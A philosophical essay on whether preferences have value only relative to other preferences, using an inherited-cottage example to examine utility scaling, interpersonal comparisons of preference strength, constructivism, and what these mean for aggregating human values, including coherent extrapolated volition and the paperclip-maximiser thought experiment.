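# Whether Preferences Matter Only Relative to Other Preferences, and What This Means for Combining a Population's Values

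## What does it mean to say that preferences matter only relative to other preferences?

Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about what follows from the fact that somebody wants something. One view is that a preference has no value by itself and counts only in relation to other preferences. This view bears on an old problem in ethics and economics, how to combine many people's wishes into one judgement about what would be best for all of them. It also bears on a newer problem in the design of artificial intelligence, whose wishes a very powerful system should carry out.

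Suppose two sisters, Ruth and Clara, inherit a cottage. Ruth wants to keep it, Clara wants to sell it, and both rank letting it to tenants for ten years second. Neither is wrong about the facts or has the better legal claim, and the choice affects nobody else. To decide whether one sister's preference should count for more, most people would first ask whether one of them has the stronger preference. Others would ask whether one outcome is better regardless of what the sisters want. The view that preferences matter only relative to other preferences casts doubt on both approaches, but for different reasons, and a person can accept one reason while rejecting the other.

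### What a utility function records

A preference is a comparative attitude in which a person ranks one outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences from objective statements of the form "X is better than Y", because a preference always belongs to some agent, and from words like "good", which evaluate one item alone. Every preference is therefore relative in a trivial sense, since if Ruth prefers keeping the cottage, she prefers it *to something*. Nobody disputes that. The dispute is over how one whole preference relates to another.

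Before the twentieth century, economists largely agreed that people choose whatever they expect to give them the most pleasure, so the size of a preference was the difference in pleasure between two options. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure such quantities accurately, and argued that social scientists should stick to the order in which people rank things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reversed the relation between preference and utility, so that preference became the basic notion and utility was derived from it. In the modern sense, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent one person's preferences. If only the order matters, then 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 2, 1 represent the same ranking of three outcomes equally well.

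John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, got more out of preferences by asking about gambles, as Frank Ramsey had done before them. Suppose a person's preferences over gambles meet four conditions:

- She can compare any two options.
- Her preferences do not run in circles.
- If she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain.
- If she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it after both have been mixed, in the same proportions, with the same third option.

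Then there is a utility function u such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility (the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities). The only other functions that represent her preferences in this way are positive affine rescalings of u, which have the form u′ = au + b with a greater than zero. Changing b moves the zero point and changing a changes the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

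Suppose Ruth finds letting the cottage exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of keeping it and a 30 per cent chance of selling it. If selling gets the number 0 and keeping gets 1, letting must get 0.7. If we multiply each number by a = 50 and add b = −10, selling becomes −10, keeping becomes 40 and letting becomes 25. Letting's number is still the gamble's expected utility, since 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × (−10) = 25. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences and predict the same choices.

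The ratio between differences is the same in both sets. The step up from selling to letting is 7/3 the size of the step from letting to keeping (0.7/0.3 on the first scale, 35/15 on the second). Ratios between the numbers themselves carry no information because they change with the scale, with letting scoring 70 per cent of what keeping scores on the first and 62.5 per cent on the second.

This does no harm when we consider only Ruth, but it can cause problems if we add the sisters' utilities and pick the option with the highest total. Suppose Clara finds letting as good as a 40 per cent chance of selling and a 60 per cent chance of keeping. Her numbers can then be 0 for keeping, 0.4 for letting and 1 for selling.

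| Ruth's numbers (keep, let, sell) | Clara's numbers (keep, let, sell) | Total for keep | Total for let | Total for sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.7, 0 | 0, 0.4, 1 | 1 | **1.1** | 1 |
| 40, 25, −10 | 0, 0.4, 1 | **40** | 25.4 | −9 |
| 1, 0.7, 0 | 0, 2, 5 | 1 | 2.7 | **5** |

The sisters' preferences are the same in all three rows, but each option wins once. The result depends on the units, which the preferences over gambles do not determine.

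### Two claims

The view that preferences matter only relative to other preferences runs together two claims:

1. The claim about strength: a preference has a size only in comparison with other preferences of the same person.
2. The claim about standpoint: satisfying a preference is good only as judged by some preference, never from no one's point of view.

If the claim about strength is right, Ruth's preference for letting over selling is more than twice as large as her preference for keeping over letting, but there is no fact about whether either is larger than any preference of Clara's. The theorem shows only that preferences over gambles don't settle how the two women's preferences compare. Something else about them, such as what they feel or what they would give up, might settle it. The numbers also may not measure strength even within one person, since Ruth may turn down a gamble because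 she dislikes risk.

The claim about standpoint is that things are good or bad only as judged by someone's preferences. Suppose Ruth gets to keep the cottage. That is good as judged by Ruth's preference, and by the preference of a friend who wishes her well, and bad as judged by Clara's. According to this claim, there is no further fact that it is good, period, that somebody got what she wanted. Constructivists, philosophers who build value out of the attitudes of those who do the valuing, have worked out the most careful versions of this idea.

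William James accepted something very like the claim about standpoint without the claim about strength. *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891) imagines a world of purely physical facts and argues that no state of it could be better than any other. If one thinking being is added, whatever it feels to be good is good, because there is no outside standard for it to get wrong. If a second being is added that is indifferent to the first, the same object can be good by one being's measure and bad by the other's, with no ground for calling either more correct. James thinks the only possible proof that a creature's demand should not be satisfied, however slight the demand or however weak the creature, is another creature's conflicting demand.

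Yet James also holds that a desire binds "to the extent of its amount", and he compares amounts between persons. God's demands, if there is a God, would carry the most obligation only because they are the largest. On this view, there could be a fact about which sister wants her way more.

One can just as easily hold the claim about strength alone. An economist might refuse on principle to compare Ruth's gains with Clara's, and still think that if both sisters prefer letting the cottage to leaving it empty, then letting it is better, and not just better from someone's standpoint. In *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman takes literally the idea that utility just represents preference, so that a utility is only an index of where an outcome sits in one person's ranking. He argues that this gives no adequate way to compare how well satisfied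 two people's preferences are. But most moralities need to compare the good of different people, for benevolence or justice. Hausman therefore uses this result to argue against the idea that a person's good consists in satisfied preferences. His argument doesn't require goodness to depend on a standpoint. If anything, the premise about morality suggests the opposite, since it assumes that people have a good which others ought to weigh.

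### Who holds the view as a single thesis?

There seems to be no canonical statement of the view that preferences matter only relative to other preferences, and the label is best understood as covering several related positions. The closest is *Desire Utilitarianism* (2002), a post on a freethought discussion forum. It rejects everything whose existence lacks independent support, including divine commands and intrinsic value, which leaves only desires. If Ruth desires something, it has value for her, and it is an objective fact that she values it. With a second person, Clara, there are three such facts: the value for Ruth, the value for Clara, and a value "all things considered" that includes both. The post reserves the word "moral" for the third because, it argues, any narrower evaluation treats the people it leaves out as tools. Moral evaluation then applies first to desires, and a right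 act is the act that a person with good desires would perform. A good desire is one that stands in the right relation to other desires, which get their value in the same way.

The author admits that this sounds circular and compares it to recursive functions in mathematics and to theories of knowledge on which beliefs support one another. The comparison is fair up to a point. Suppose the value of each desire is proportional to the sum of the values of the other desires, each multiplied by how far the first desire helps to fulfil it. If every desire helps every other at least a little, these equations have a solution in which all the values are positive, and it is unique except that every value can be multiplied by the same constant. A circular definition of this kind can therefore settle the relative value of desires, though not their absolute value. But such a solution is no longer guaranteed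 when some desires thwart others, as Ruth's and Clara's do, and choosing the multipliers already requires a way of measuring help across persons.

In a LessWrong discussion, *While we're on the subject of metaethics*, which credits the theory to the writer Alonzo Fyfe, one commenter reports having read Fyfe's book and general article and found no calculus for weighing desires against each other.

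*Desire Utilitarianism* rejects any rule that counts some desires and ignores others, because only an intrinsic "ought-to-be-includedness" could justify it. But counting everyone's desires is also a rule. If no intrinsic fact can justify excluding a person's desires, it is hard to see what could justify including them, except that somebody wants them included.

### What the view is not

Cultural relativism ties right and wrong to the code of a society, so a custom against selling family land would settle the matter against Clara. On the claim about standpoint, custom matters only through what people want, including what Clara wants. James advises the philosopher to put the community's customs at the top of the scale because they have come through a long experiment in satisfying as many demands as possible. This may resemble relativism, but it differs because James values customs for satisfying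 demands and leaves anyone free to break a rule in search of an arrangement that provokes fewer complaints.

The view is also not about status. If Ruth wants a finer cottage than her neighbour's, the content of her preference is relative to what somebody else has. But that doesn't determine how strong the preference is or from whose standpoint its satisfaction is good.

The claim about standpoint can also sound like selfishness. In *Desirism versus Egoism*, Fyfe (2012) makes the good reply that people confuse desires *of* the self with desires *in* the self. Clara acts on her own desires whenever she acts intentionally, but she may desire that a friend can pay for an operation.

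Preference utilitarianism is the hardest view to distinguish from this one, because it too starts only from preferences. Roughly, it holds that satisfied preferences are what is good and that the right act is the one that produces the most satisfaction in total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the underlying theory of value preferentialism, and notes that few people defend it for every preference; most defenders restrict it to refined preferences of some kind. People who accept the claim about strength will object that there is no total to maximise, since the sisters' utilities have no common unit, and those who accept the claim about standpoint will ask whom the total is good for.

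The two positions can still be similar. James concludes that the philosopher should "satisfy at all times as many demands as we can", which is effectively preference utilitarianism. He reaches this conclusion from the philosopher's wish to find a single order among everyone's ideals, and he says that this wish is one more ideal, added by the philosopher. So his principle may be consistent with the claim about standpoint, but only as a principle that people with that wish have reason to follow.

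### What is at stake

An aggregate of human values is a single ranking or utility function meant to represent the values of a whole group. The simplest kind multiplies each person's utility by a number, the weight, and adds the results. In the table above, multiplying Ruth's utilities by 50 gives her fifty times the weight, while the shift of −10 lowers all her numbers equally and so cannot change which option wins. If the claim about strength is true, studying the sisters' preferences over gambles cannot reveal the correct weights, and whoever builds the aggregate has to get them from another source. Better information about what to prefer may not remove this need. Some theories hold that moral facts consist in what a community of idealised advisors would prefer. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, points out that these theories face their own aggregation problem, because the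 advisors might still disagree.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is the most ambitious proposal to use such an aggregate. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more and understood themselves better, and act on the wishes they would then share. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives an example for one person. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so one brings lemonade, guessing that the friend would ask for it if they knew. Extrapolating for many people is harder, because Ruth and Clara could each know everything about the cottage and still want what she wants now. The claim about strength is then a problem for any method of compromising between them, and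 the claim about standpoint is a problem for the idea that consulting everybody favours nobody. *CEV: a utilitarian critique* would welcome a reasonable extrapolation of its author's own values but objects to mixing in humanity's, because some people want to spread life through the universe regardless of the suffering it brings, and others want members of rival religions to suffer eternal torture.

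## Does a preference have a strength that can be compared between people?

The sisters' preferences over gambles leave the units of their utilities open, so any of the three options for the cottage can come out on top. On the claim about strength, nothing else could fix the units either. The worry is an old one. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, opens with a remark by Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, that one "might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" as add one man's happiness to another's. The modern argument is more exact than Bentham's:

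1. A person's choices show only how she trades some outcomes against others.
2. If one utility function fits all her choices, every positive affine rescaling of it fits them equally well, and we can rescale Ruth's function while leaving Clara's alone.
3. Whether Ruth's gain comes out larger than Clara's depends on how we scale the two functions.
4. So nothing in the sisters' choices settles whose preference is stronger.
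5. There is nothing more to the strength of a preference than what choices could show.
6. So there is no fact about whose preference is stronger.

The argument is hard to fault as far as step 4. It also covers choices that concern other people. If Ruth gives way because Clara seems to mind more, her choice shows how much she cares about Clara's wishes compared with her own, which is another of Ruth's trade-offs. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* explains that a preference relates one person to outcomes, so a comparison has to bring in a second person from somewhere. The paper is about how to get around this problem.

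Step 5 is much more doubtful. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not require comparisons between people, but this does not show that the strengths of different people's preferences cannot be compared.

### What Robbins showed

The economist Lionel Robbins gave the best-known version of the argument in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), where he attacked a popular case for redistribution. According to that case, the more income a person has, the less she values an extra pound. A rich man therefore values an extra pound less than a poor man does, and moving money from rich to poor raises total utility, provided production doesn't suffer. Robbins accepted that each person values extra income less as she gets more of it, but he denied that we can infer anything from this about how one person's valuation compares with another's.

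Robbins illustrated the difference with two disagreements. Suppose we disagree about whether A, at certain prices, prefers one good to another. We can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. But suppose we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Asking them won't settle it if each claims to have more. Examining their bloodstreams, he wrote, "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction", and neither A nor B can look into the other's mind.

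Robbins then imagined someone from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. We could call this claim hateful, but we couldn't refute it, and we couldn't prove that everyone has the same capacity for satisfaction either. Robbins thought Western democracies assume equal capacity for certain purposes because the assumption is convenient or their ethics demand it. He thought economists should stop presenting that assumption as science.

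Robbins wanted economists to go on making recommendations, but to state openly their assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. Many readers thought he had ruled out comparisons between people altogether, a reading he rejected in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), a reply to his fellow economist Roy Harrod. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes him describing his politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and calling most political calculations that don't treat people as equals "morally revolting". *Values in Economic Science* dates the start of the New Welfare Economics, which did eliminate such comparisons, to 1939.

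So Robbins argued for something like step 4 and didn't need step 6. A comparison isn't false or meaningless just because we can't test it, unless we also assume that there are no facts beyond our tests. He also seems to conflate two assumptions, that people have equal capacities for satisfaction and that policy should treat them as equals. Only the second is plainly ethical. The man who boasts of his caste might be right that he has a greater capacity for satisfaction and still have no claim to a larger income.

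### Ice cream and a stabbing

An example from an online forum also challenges the claim about strength. Either Peter gets ice cream and Nina is stabbed, or neither thing happens. Peter prefers the first outcome, Nina prefers the second, and neither cares what the other wants. In a second case, a shop will make only one batch of ice cream, and Peter wants chocolate while Nina wants vanilla. If we consider only the two outcomes in each case, the preferences have the same structure. Each person ranks one outcome above the other, and gambles between the two give no further information, because each person just wants the higher chance of his or her favourite. Yet almost everyone thinks that Nina has far more at stake than Peter in the first case, and hardly anyone thinks so in the second.

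A defender of the claim about strength can reply that the two cases look alike only because we have left out most of what the people involved prefer. Suppose Peter and Nina have the same preferences about what happens to themselves, and each finds an ordinary afternoon as good as a gamble with a 99.99 per cent chance of ice cream and a 0.01 per cent chance of being stabbed. If ice cream has a value of 1 and being stabbed has a value of 0, the ordinary afternoon has a value of 0.9999. For each of them, avoiding a stabbing is then 9,999 times as large a gain as getting ice cream. The flavour dispute involves no such difference, so the wider pattern of preferences does distinguish the two cases.

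This reply explains why Nina's preference is large *for her* and Peter's small *for him*, but it doesn't let us compare the two. If we multiply all of Peter's utilities by 10,000, his gain from the ice cream becomes 1, Nina's loss from the stabbing is still 0.9999, and the total favours the ice cream. The new numbers fit every choice Peter or Nina would ever make as well as the old ones did. So anyone who thinks the new numbers are absurd must be relying on something besides choices.

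The judgement that Nina's preference not to be stabbed outweighs Peter's preference for ice cream seems to be largely about harm, with some room left for how strongly Nina wants to avoid it. Suppose Peter would give up his life savings for one bowl. Most people still wouldn't let Nina be stabbed so that he could have it. Or suppose Nina understands the injury and would accept it for the price of a coffee. Many people would still think the stabbing much worse than a missed dessert, although probably less bad than before.

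There are independent reasons to distinguish what people prefer from what is good for them. *Ethics out of Economics* (Broome 1999) defines preferring A to B as being disposed to choose A over B, and argues that what a person prefers in this sense may be worse for her. Broome brushes his teeth thoroughly because he thinks it protects them, but his dentist suspects that it is wearing them out. He also describes a valley in which a flood will ruin the farmers on one side of the river and enrich those on the other. Each farmer is confident that the river will spare her side, so all of them oppose paying for flood defences. Broome is inclined to think that the government should respect their unanimous wish, but he still maintains that building the defences would be better. He bases this on what would happen to the farmers, since modest prosperity for everyone is better than ruin for half.

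The ice cream example therefore refutes the view that we can never sensibly compare what two people have at stake, but not the narrower claim that *preferences*, understood as dispositions to choose, have no common measure. If that narrower claim is right, and the difference between a stabbing and a dessert lies in harm, then an aggregate based only on people's choices cannot reflect that difference, and whoever builds it also has to supply a theory of harm.

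### Felt intensity and attention

The most natural objection to step 5 is that preferences have a felt intensity that choices don't fully express. Imagine two people who value vanilla twice as much as chocolate and would climb the same number of stairs to get it. One feels strongly about everything, while the other is so even-tempered that he doesn't mind missing the vanilla or climbing the stairs. Their utility functions are identical, but the first person's preference seems stronger. A more extreme case is a person sealed in a box who can feel things but can't act. She makes no choices, but it would be strange to conclude that nothing matters to her more than anything else.

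I take these cases to count heavily against step 5.

They don't yet supply a measure, though, and the first difficulty is deciding which feeling to measure. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, the economist Arthur Pigou (1951) pointed out that the satisfaction a person gets from something isn't always in proportion to how intensely she desired it, since people desire things that disappoint them. He quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's remark that he does not judge pleasures greater exactly in proportion to their pull on his will. Ruth could therefore rank above Clara on a measure of satisfaction but below her on a measure of desire. Many preferences also come with little feeling of either kind. A woman may calmly judge a 10 per cent risk of death tomorrow better than a lifetime of severe pain, or care a great deal about what happens to her family's land after her death without feeling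 much about it on most days.

Attention seems easier to measure, but using it to compare the strength of people's desires still requires an assumption. A strong desire draws a person's attention to whatever bears on it and holds it there, which psychologists can observe. If the cottage takes up 60 per cent of Ruth's attention and 60 per cent of Clara's, we can conclude that they want their outcomes equally only if we assume that full attention amounts to the same thing in both women. Attention also isn't always a good guide to strength, since an itch can take up more of it than a considered wish about one's children.

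Robbins's remark about blood applies to any such measure, but it is less decisive than it sounds. The height of mercury in a tube is not heat either, yet we use it to measure temperature because we have a theory of how the two are connected. If some process in the brain rose and fell with reported intensity in every person studied, the simplest explanation might be that the same amount of it produces the same intensity in everyone, and accepting that explanation would be an ordinary scientific inference. But a rival theory, on which Clara's brain produces twice the feeling from the same amount of the process, would predict all the same reports.

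### Imagining another person's situation

R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), tried to turn the comparison into one that a single person can make. Suppose he wants to park his car where somebody else has left a bicycle, and the owner would rather he didn't move it. Hare's method has four steps:

1. He imagines the owner's situation fully, taking on the owner's body, character and desires as well as his position in the street.
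2. If he really succeeds, Hare argues, he now acquires a preference about what should happen to *him* if he were in that situation, and this preference is as strong as the owner's.
3. He then has two preferences of his own, one for parking and one against having the bicycle moved if he were its owner, and can weigh them as he weighs any two of his own wishes.
4. A moral judgement has to apply equally to all situations alike in their universal properties, whoever occupies which place in them, so he ought to follow the stronger preference.

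If moving the bicycle is a small nuisance and not being able to park is a large one, the driver should move it, just as he would if the bicycle were his. Applying this reasoning to everyone affected gives a form of preference utilitarianism. Hare thought comparing preferences between people posed no special problem for this view once we set aside doubts about whether other people have minds.

Allan Gibbard later named the second step the Conditional Reflection Principle, which is disputable. Someone can know exactly how badly he would want a drug if he were addicted, and still prefer now that nobody give it to him in that case. Hare could answer that this person hasn't fully imagined the craving, but then "fully" seems to mean "in a way that produces the same preference", and the principle becomes true by definition.

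Even if the principle is true, it doesn't answer the claim about strength. The imagined preference has to be *as strong as* the owner's, which makes sense only if the owner's preference already has a strength on a scale that Hare shares. A placid man who imagines being an excitable one may imagine the excitable man's wishes too weakly. To correct this, he would need to know how strong the actual wishes were. People may well use imagination to estimate the strength of others' preferences, and it may often work, but it can't make those strengths comparable if they weren't already.

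### Comparing in order to interpret

All the replies so far are ways to compare two separate people who already have preferences. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* calls this the "standard picture": we first measure each person's preferences with a utility function, then compare the utilities, and then reach a judgement. The philosopher Donald Davidson rejected that order in *Judging Interpersonal Interests* (1986).

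Davidson's argument starts from how we find out what anybody wants. We see movements and hear sounds, and have to work out beliefs, desires and meanings from them all at once. If Nina backs away from a knife, she may want to avoid being stabbed, or she may want to be stabbed and believe that backing away will bring it about. Many other combinations of belief and desire also fit what she does. We choose among them by assuming that she is mostly reasonable and mostly wants things that we can see some point in wanting, which Davidson called the principle of charity. This means that we use our own values as a standard whenever we attribute desires to someone else, so on his view we have already compared Nina with ourselves by the time we know what she prefers.

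This undermines Robbins's contrast between the two disagreements. If Davidson is right, finding out that A prefers one good to another already relies on treating A as somewhat like us, so it isn't the purely scientific operation Robbins took it to be. An economist who distrusts all comparisons would then have to distrust ordinary claims about preference too.

But it is less clear that charity gives us a common unit. An interpreter may conclude that Nina's priorities resemble his own, with injury far worse than a missed dessert, and that would explain what she does. Assuming that her whole scale is also the same size as his would make her no easier to understand, since she would behave the same way if everything mattered twice as much to her. Different interpreters also start from different values, so one might find Ruth's attachment to the cottage easier to understand, and another Clara's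 wish to be rid of it. Davidson has a good argument that we can't attribute preferences without making *some* comparison, but as far as I can see, it doesn't show that the comparison extends to amounts.

The philosopher Robert Williams has recently tried to go further. He thinks a central reason people reject such comparisons is that they are puzzled about what could ground them. He tries to remove that puzzlement with a general theory of the more basic facts that give someone a desire of a given strength. This is the right kind of answer to step 5, since it would explain what strength consists in besides choice. It also makes comparisons depend on whether the theory is correct.

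The subtitle of Gibbard's 1986 paper, *Preference, Good, and the Intrinsic Reward of a Life*, names three things that one might compare. Comparing how rewarding two lives are has an advantage over comparing preferences, because people can discuss health, friendship and suffering without first finding a unit for strength of preference. It helps with the stabbing for the same reason that a theory of harm does. But Ruth and Clara may disagree about what makes a life rewarding, and then we need some way to decide between their standards before making the comparison.

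### Does it matter that there is no natural unit?

People sometimes defend the claim about strength by saying that well-being has no natural unit. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, agrees that it has none, but explains why this matters less than it seems to. Suppose we measure well-being in utils and somebody else uses shmutils, with 1 util equal to *k* shmutils. The choice of unit can't affect which policy is better. Mass has no natural unit either, and using grams or kilograms can't affect which of two stones is heavier.

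Changing from kilograms to grams multiplies *every* mass by 1,000. The claim about strength permits a separate multiplier for each person, which is like converting Ruth's suitcase to grams, leaving Clara's in kilograms and asking which number is bigger. Nebel notes that only a serial dictatorship can keep the same ranking of outcomes under all such rescalings and also count an outcome as better whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody. In a serial dictatorship, one person's well-being, say Ruth's, decides the ranking unless she is equally well off either way, in which case Clara's decides.

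Nebel's main argument concerns a subtler confusion, between changing the unit and changing people's lives. A rule might add up well-being but give priority to people below a threshold of 50 utils. If two people can have either 45 each or 60 and 30, the totals are equal, but the rule favours 45 each because it gives priority to the person who would otherwise have 30. Doubling all the numbers gives 90 each or 120 and 60. Everyone is then above 50, so the rule treats the options as equally good. Many theorists would reject the rule because its ranking changes, arguing that doubling the numbers only changes the scale.

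Nebel replies that the doubling could mean two things. If we have halved the unit, the threshold doubles too, to 100 of the new units, and the rule still favours the equal outcome. If everybody's life has really become twice as good, the threshold stays where it was, and a different verdict is not odd. Water boils at the same temperature whatever scale we use, but doubling a kettle's actual temperature may well make it boil. Nebel thinks the mistake is to treat levels of well-being as bare numbers when they are quantities with a dimension, like 5 kilograms. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel goes further and replaces the numbers with the properties they are supposed to represent.

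None of this proves that different people's well-being is comparable, which Nebel assumes for his main argument. But someone who denies it needs to show more than the lack of a natural unit. Mass has no natural unit either, and this is harmless because we can put any two stones on the same balance. With preferences, no choice compares the strength of Ruth's wish with that of Clara's, and each of the replies above is an attempt to find another way to compare them.

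### How far rough comparisons go

Perhaps we can make some comparisons between people but not others. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) develops this middle position. If Zara and everyone she loves are healthy and safe, while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp, it seems uncontroversial that she is better off. If they live in similar comfort, it may be impossible to say which of them is happier. Pivato allows that this may be because we don't know the complete ranking, or because there is no fact about the close cases.

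He also observes that people routinely compare themselves at different times. A woman may say she was happier at university than at school, although she wanted different things at each age, so a difference in preferences doesn't by itself prevent comparison. This gives some support to comparisons between people, but she remembers being her earlier self and has no similar connection to anyone else.

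How much a rough comparison can settle depends on the case. Suppose we know only that neither person's scale is more than ten times as large as the other's. That is enough to rank Nina's safety above Peter's ice cream, because the total favours the ice cream only if his scale is more than 9,999 times as large as hers. It is not enough to decide about the cottage. If the distance between best and worst is 1 for Clara and *r* for Ruth, keeping the cottage scores *r*, letting scores 0.7*r* + 0.4, and selling scores 1. Letting wins only if *r* is between 6/7 and 4/3 (about 0.86 and 1.33). Selling wins below that range and keeping wins above it, so knowing only that *r* is between a tenth and ten leaves all three options open.

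## Is satisfying a preference good from no one's point of view?

Suppose somebody found a way to fix the units, and the distance between best and worst turned out to be three times as large for Clara as for Ruth. Selling the cottage would then have the highest total. Clara would have a reason to want a sale, but to conclude that a stranger has one too, we would also have to assume that it is good for the stronger preference to win. According to the claim about standpoint, that assumption can be true only relative to somebody's preferences.

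### Street's version of the claim

The philosopher Sharon Street gave this idea an exact form in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008). On her view, a fact is a reason for a person to do something because the judgement that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" her other judgements about reasons. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, classes this as a subjectivist view, since a person's reasons then depend on what she in fact values. The scrutiny works roughly like this:

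1. We take everything the person values, together with the facts, including facts she doesn't know.
2. We work out what her values commit her to, using only rules that a person has to follow in order to count as valuing anything. Suppose someone claims to have conclusive reason to get to Rome at once, knows that flying is the only way, and sees no reason at all to board a plane. Street would say that she hasn't really made the judgement she claims to have made.
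3. A value judgement is correct for her if it follows from her other values and the facts, and mistaken if they count against it.

Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains the view with Street's example of two simple organisms, one whose only value is survival and one whose only value is its own death. If each comes across a plant it doesn't know is poisonous, the first has a reason to leave the plant alone and the second has a reason to eat it. Either could be mistaken about what it has reason to do. But neither is wrong to have its basic value, because it has no other value that could count against it.

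Street doesn't distinguish between valuing something and judging it valuable, but preferences are a broader category than values. Lenman (2000), in *Preferences in their Place*, borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a heroin addict who desperately wants the next fix but doesn't value it at all. The claim about standpoint is therefore most plausible if the preferences used to judge what is good are ones that survive a person's own scrutiny. More precisely, satisfying Ruth's preference is good relative to a given person exactly when that person's values, corrected in light of one another and the facts, favour satisfying it. There is no further fact that satisfying it is good from no one's point of view.

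### The point of view of the universe

Sidgwick gave the classic statement of the opposing view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He held that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe, and that a rational being should aim at good in general. Thomas Nagel defended a similar standpoint in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argued that each of us can step back from our own position and see ourselves as one person among many, and that some of our reasons still hold when we do. If Ruth has a bad headache, for example, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral because they apply to everyone, no matter who has the headache.

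Neither Sidgwick nor Nagel thought that satisfied preferences have this kind of value. Sidgwick believed pleasure was the only ultimate good. Nagel denied that a person's badly wanting to climb Kilimanjaro gives everyone a reason to want the climb to succeed. He thought the climber's reason comes from having adopted the project, which other people haven't done. If satisfied preferences did have this kind of value, an aggregate of preferences would measure something that everyone has reason to promote.

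If an egoist says that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, Sidgwick can ask why anyone else's happiness should be less good. But Sidgwick conceded that he had no argument to move an egoist who says only that he has reason to pursue his own happiness. So a person can refuse to take up the impersonal standpoint without self-contradiction, and even someone who takes it up may not think that satisfying preferences matters from that standpoint.

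### A satisfied wish or the thing wished for?

Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, distinguish two interpretations of the preference utilitarian view that value comes from preferences. Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens* ("Value Grounded in Preference"), illustrates the difference with people who want the rainforest to survive for its own sake. Österberg defends the satisfaction interpretation, on which the value lies in these people getting what they want. Rabinowicz defends the object interpretation, on which the value lies in the rainforest's survival. He thinks only that preference utilitarianism is more reasonable in this form, if it is reasonable at all.

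The interpretations go with different pictures of impartiality. A *spectator* stands back from everybody's concerns and wishes everybody well. She can be glad that Ruth got her way without caring what happens to the cottage. A *participant* identifies with other people and takes on their preferences, so she comes to want the cottage kept because Ruth wants it. Rabinowicz connects the participant with David Hume, who based morality on sympathy, and, simplifying somewhat, connects the spectator with Immanuel Kant.

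The difference matters most for a preference that nobody else shares. Suppose Ruth wants a patch of lichen on the cottage wall to survive, for the lichen's own sake, and everyone else is indifferent. As forms of utilitarianism, both interpretations imply that everyone should give the lichen some weight. But suppose a harmless pill would make Ruth want, just as strongly, to have the lichen scraped off. On the satisfaction interpretation, giving her the pill and scraping the wall is as good as leaving the lichen alone, since she gets what she wants either way. On the object interpretation, giving her the pill and scraping the wall may be a loss, because Ruth may now want the lichen to survive even if she stops caring about it.

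One of Rabinowicz's arguments for the object interpretation is that it fits what motivates people. Someone who wants to understand the theory of relativity out of pure curiosity cares about understanding it, and may not care at all that this will fulfill one of her desires. Another argument comes from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher. On the satisfaction interpretation, only the satisfaction of preferences matters, but if people accepted this and so stopped wanting anything else, they would have no preferences left to satisfy.

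These two arguments seem good, but they don't show that an indifferent stranger has a reason to protect the lichen. The object interpretation gives a reason to someone who has taken on Ruth's preference, and the stranger hasn't. Rabinowicz thinks that people project value onto the world from their own perspectives and that no values are visible from a fully detached one, so he doesn't claim to find the lichen's value from a neutral standpoint either. The satisfaction interpretation keeps the detached standpoint, but its defenders then have to explain why getting what one wants matters if nothing that anyone wants does. Rabinowicz allows that fulfilment might be one value among many, since many people care about it for its own sake, but he finds it hard to understand how it could be the only one.

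### Does Clippy's wish give anyone else a reason?

Discussions of AI often use the example of Clippy, an imagined AI system whose only goal is for the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible. Clippy has made no factual mistake and has no other values that conflict with this goal, so on Street's account she has every reason to make paperclips. Does Ruth have any reason to make a paperclip for her?

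Suppose Clippy has feelings. She lies awake hoping for more paperclips and would be delighted by each new one. Many people would bend a piece of wire into a paperclip for her, even if she would never find out. Now suppose she has no feelings and is a mobile factory whose software reliably turns metal into paperclips. Most people would lose their sympathy, although her ranking of outcomes hasn't changed. If satisfying a preference were good simply because it is a preference, the missing feelings shouldn't matter.

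One could reply that only things with feelings have preferences in the sense that counts. That would explain the difference, and it would also exclude thermostats and forest fires, whose behaviour we can sometimes predict by pretending that they want things. But the reply doesn't resolve the case of a Clippy with feelings. Suppose trillions of such Clippies live in distant galaxies, and we could satisfy more preferences by building paperclip factories than by building hospitals, though the Clippies would never know which we built. Few people would think we had to give up the hospitals.

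We can then replace the Clippies with sadists, each of whom wants someone to suffer in a particular patch of desert that none of them will ever see. With enough sadists, the total is higher if the suffering happens. Anyone who wants to exclude their preferences needs a view about which preferences are worth satisfying, since the sadists' preferences are still preferences.

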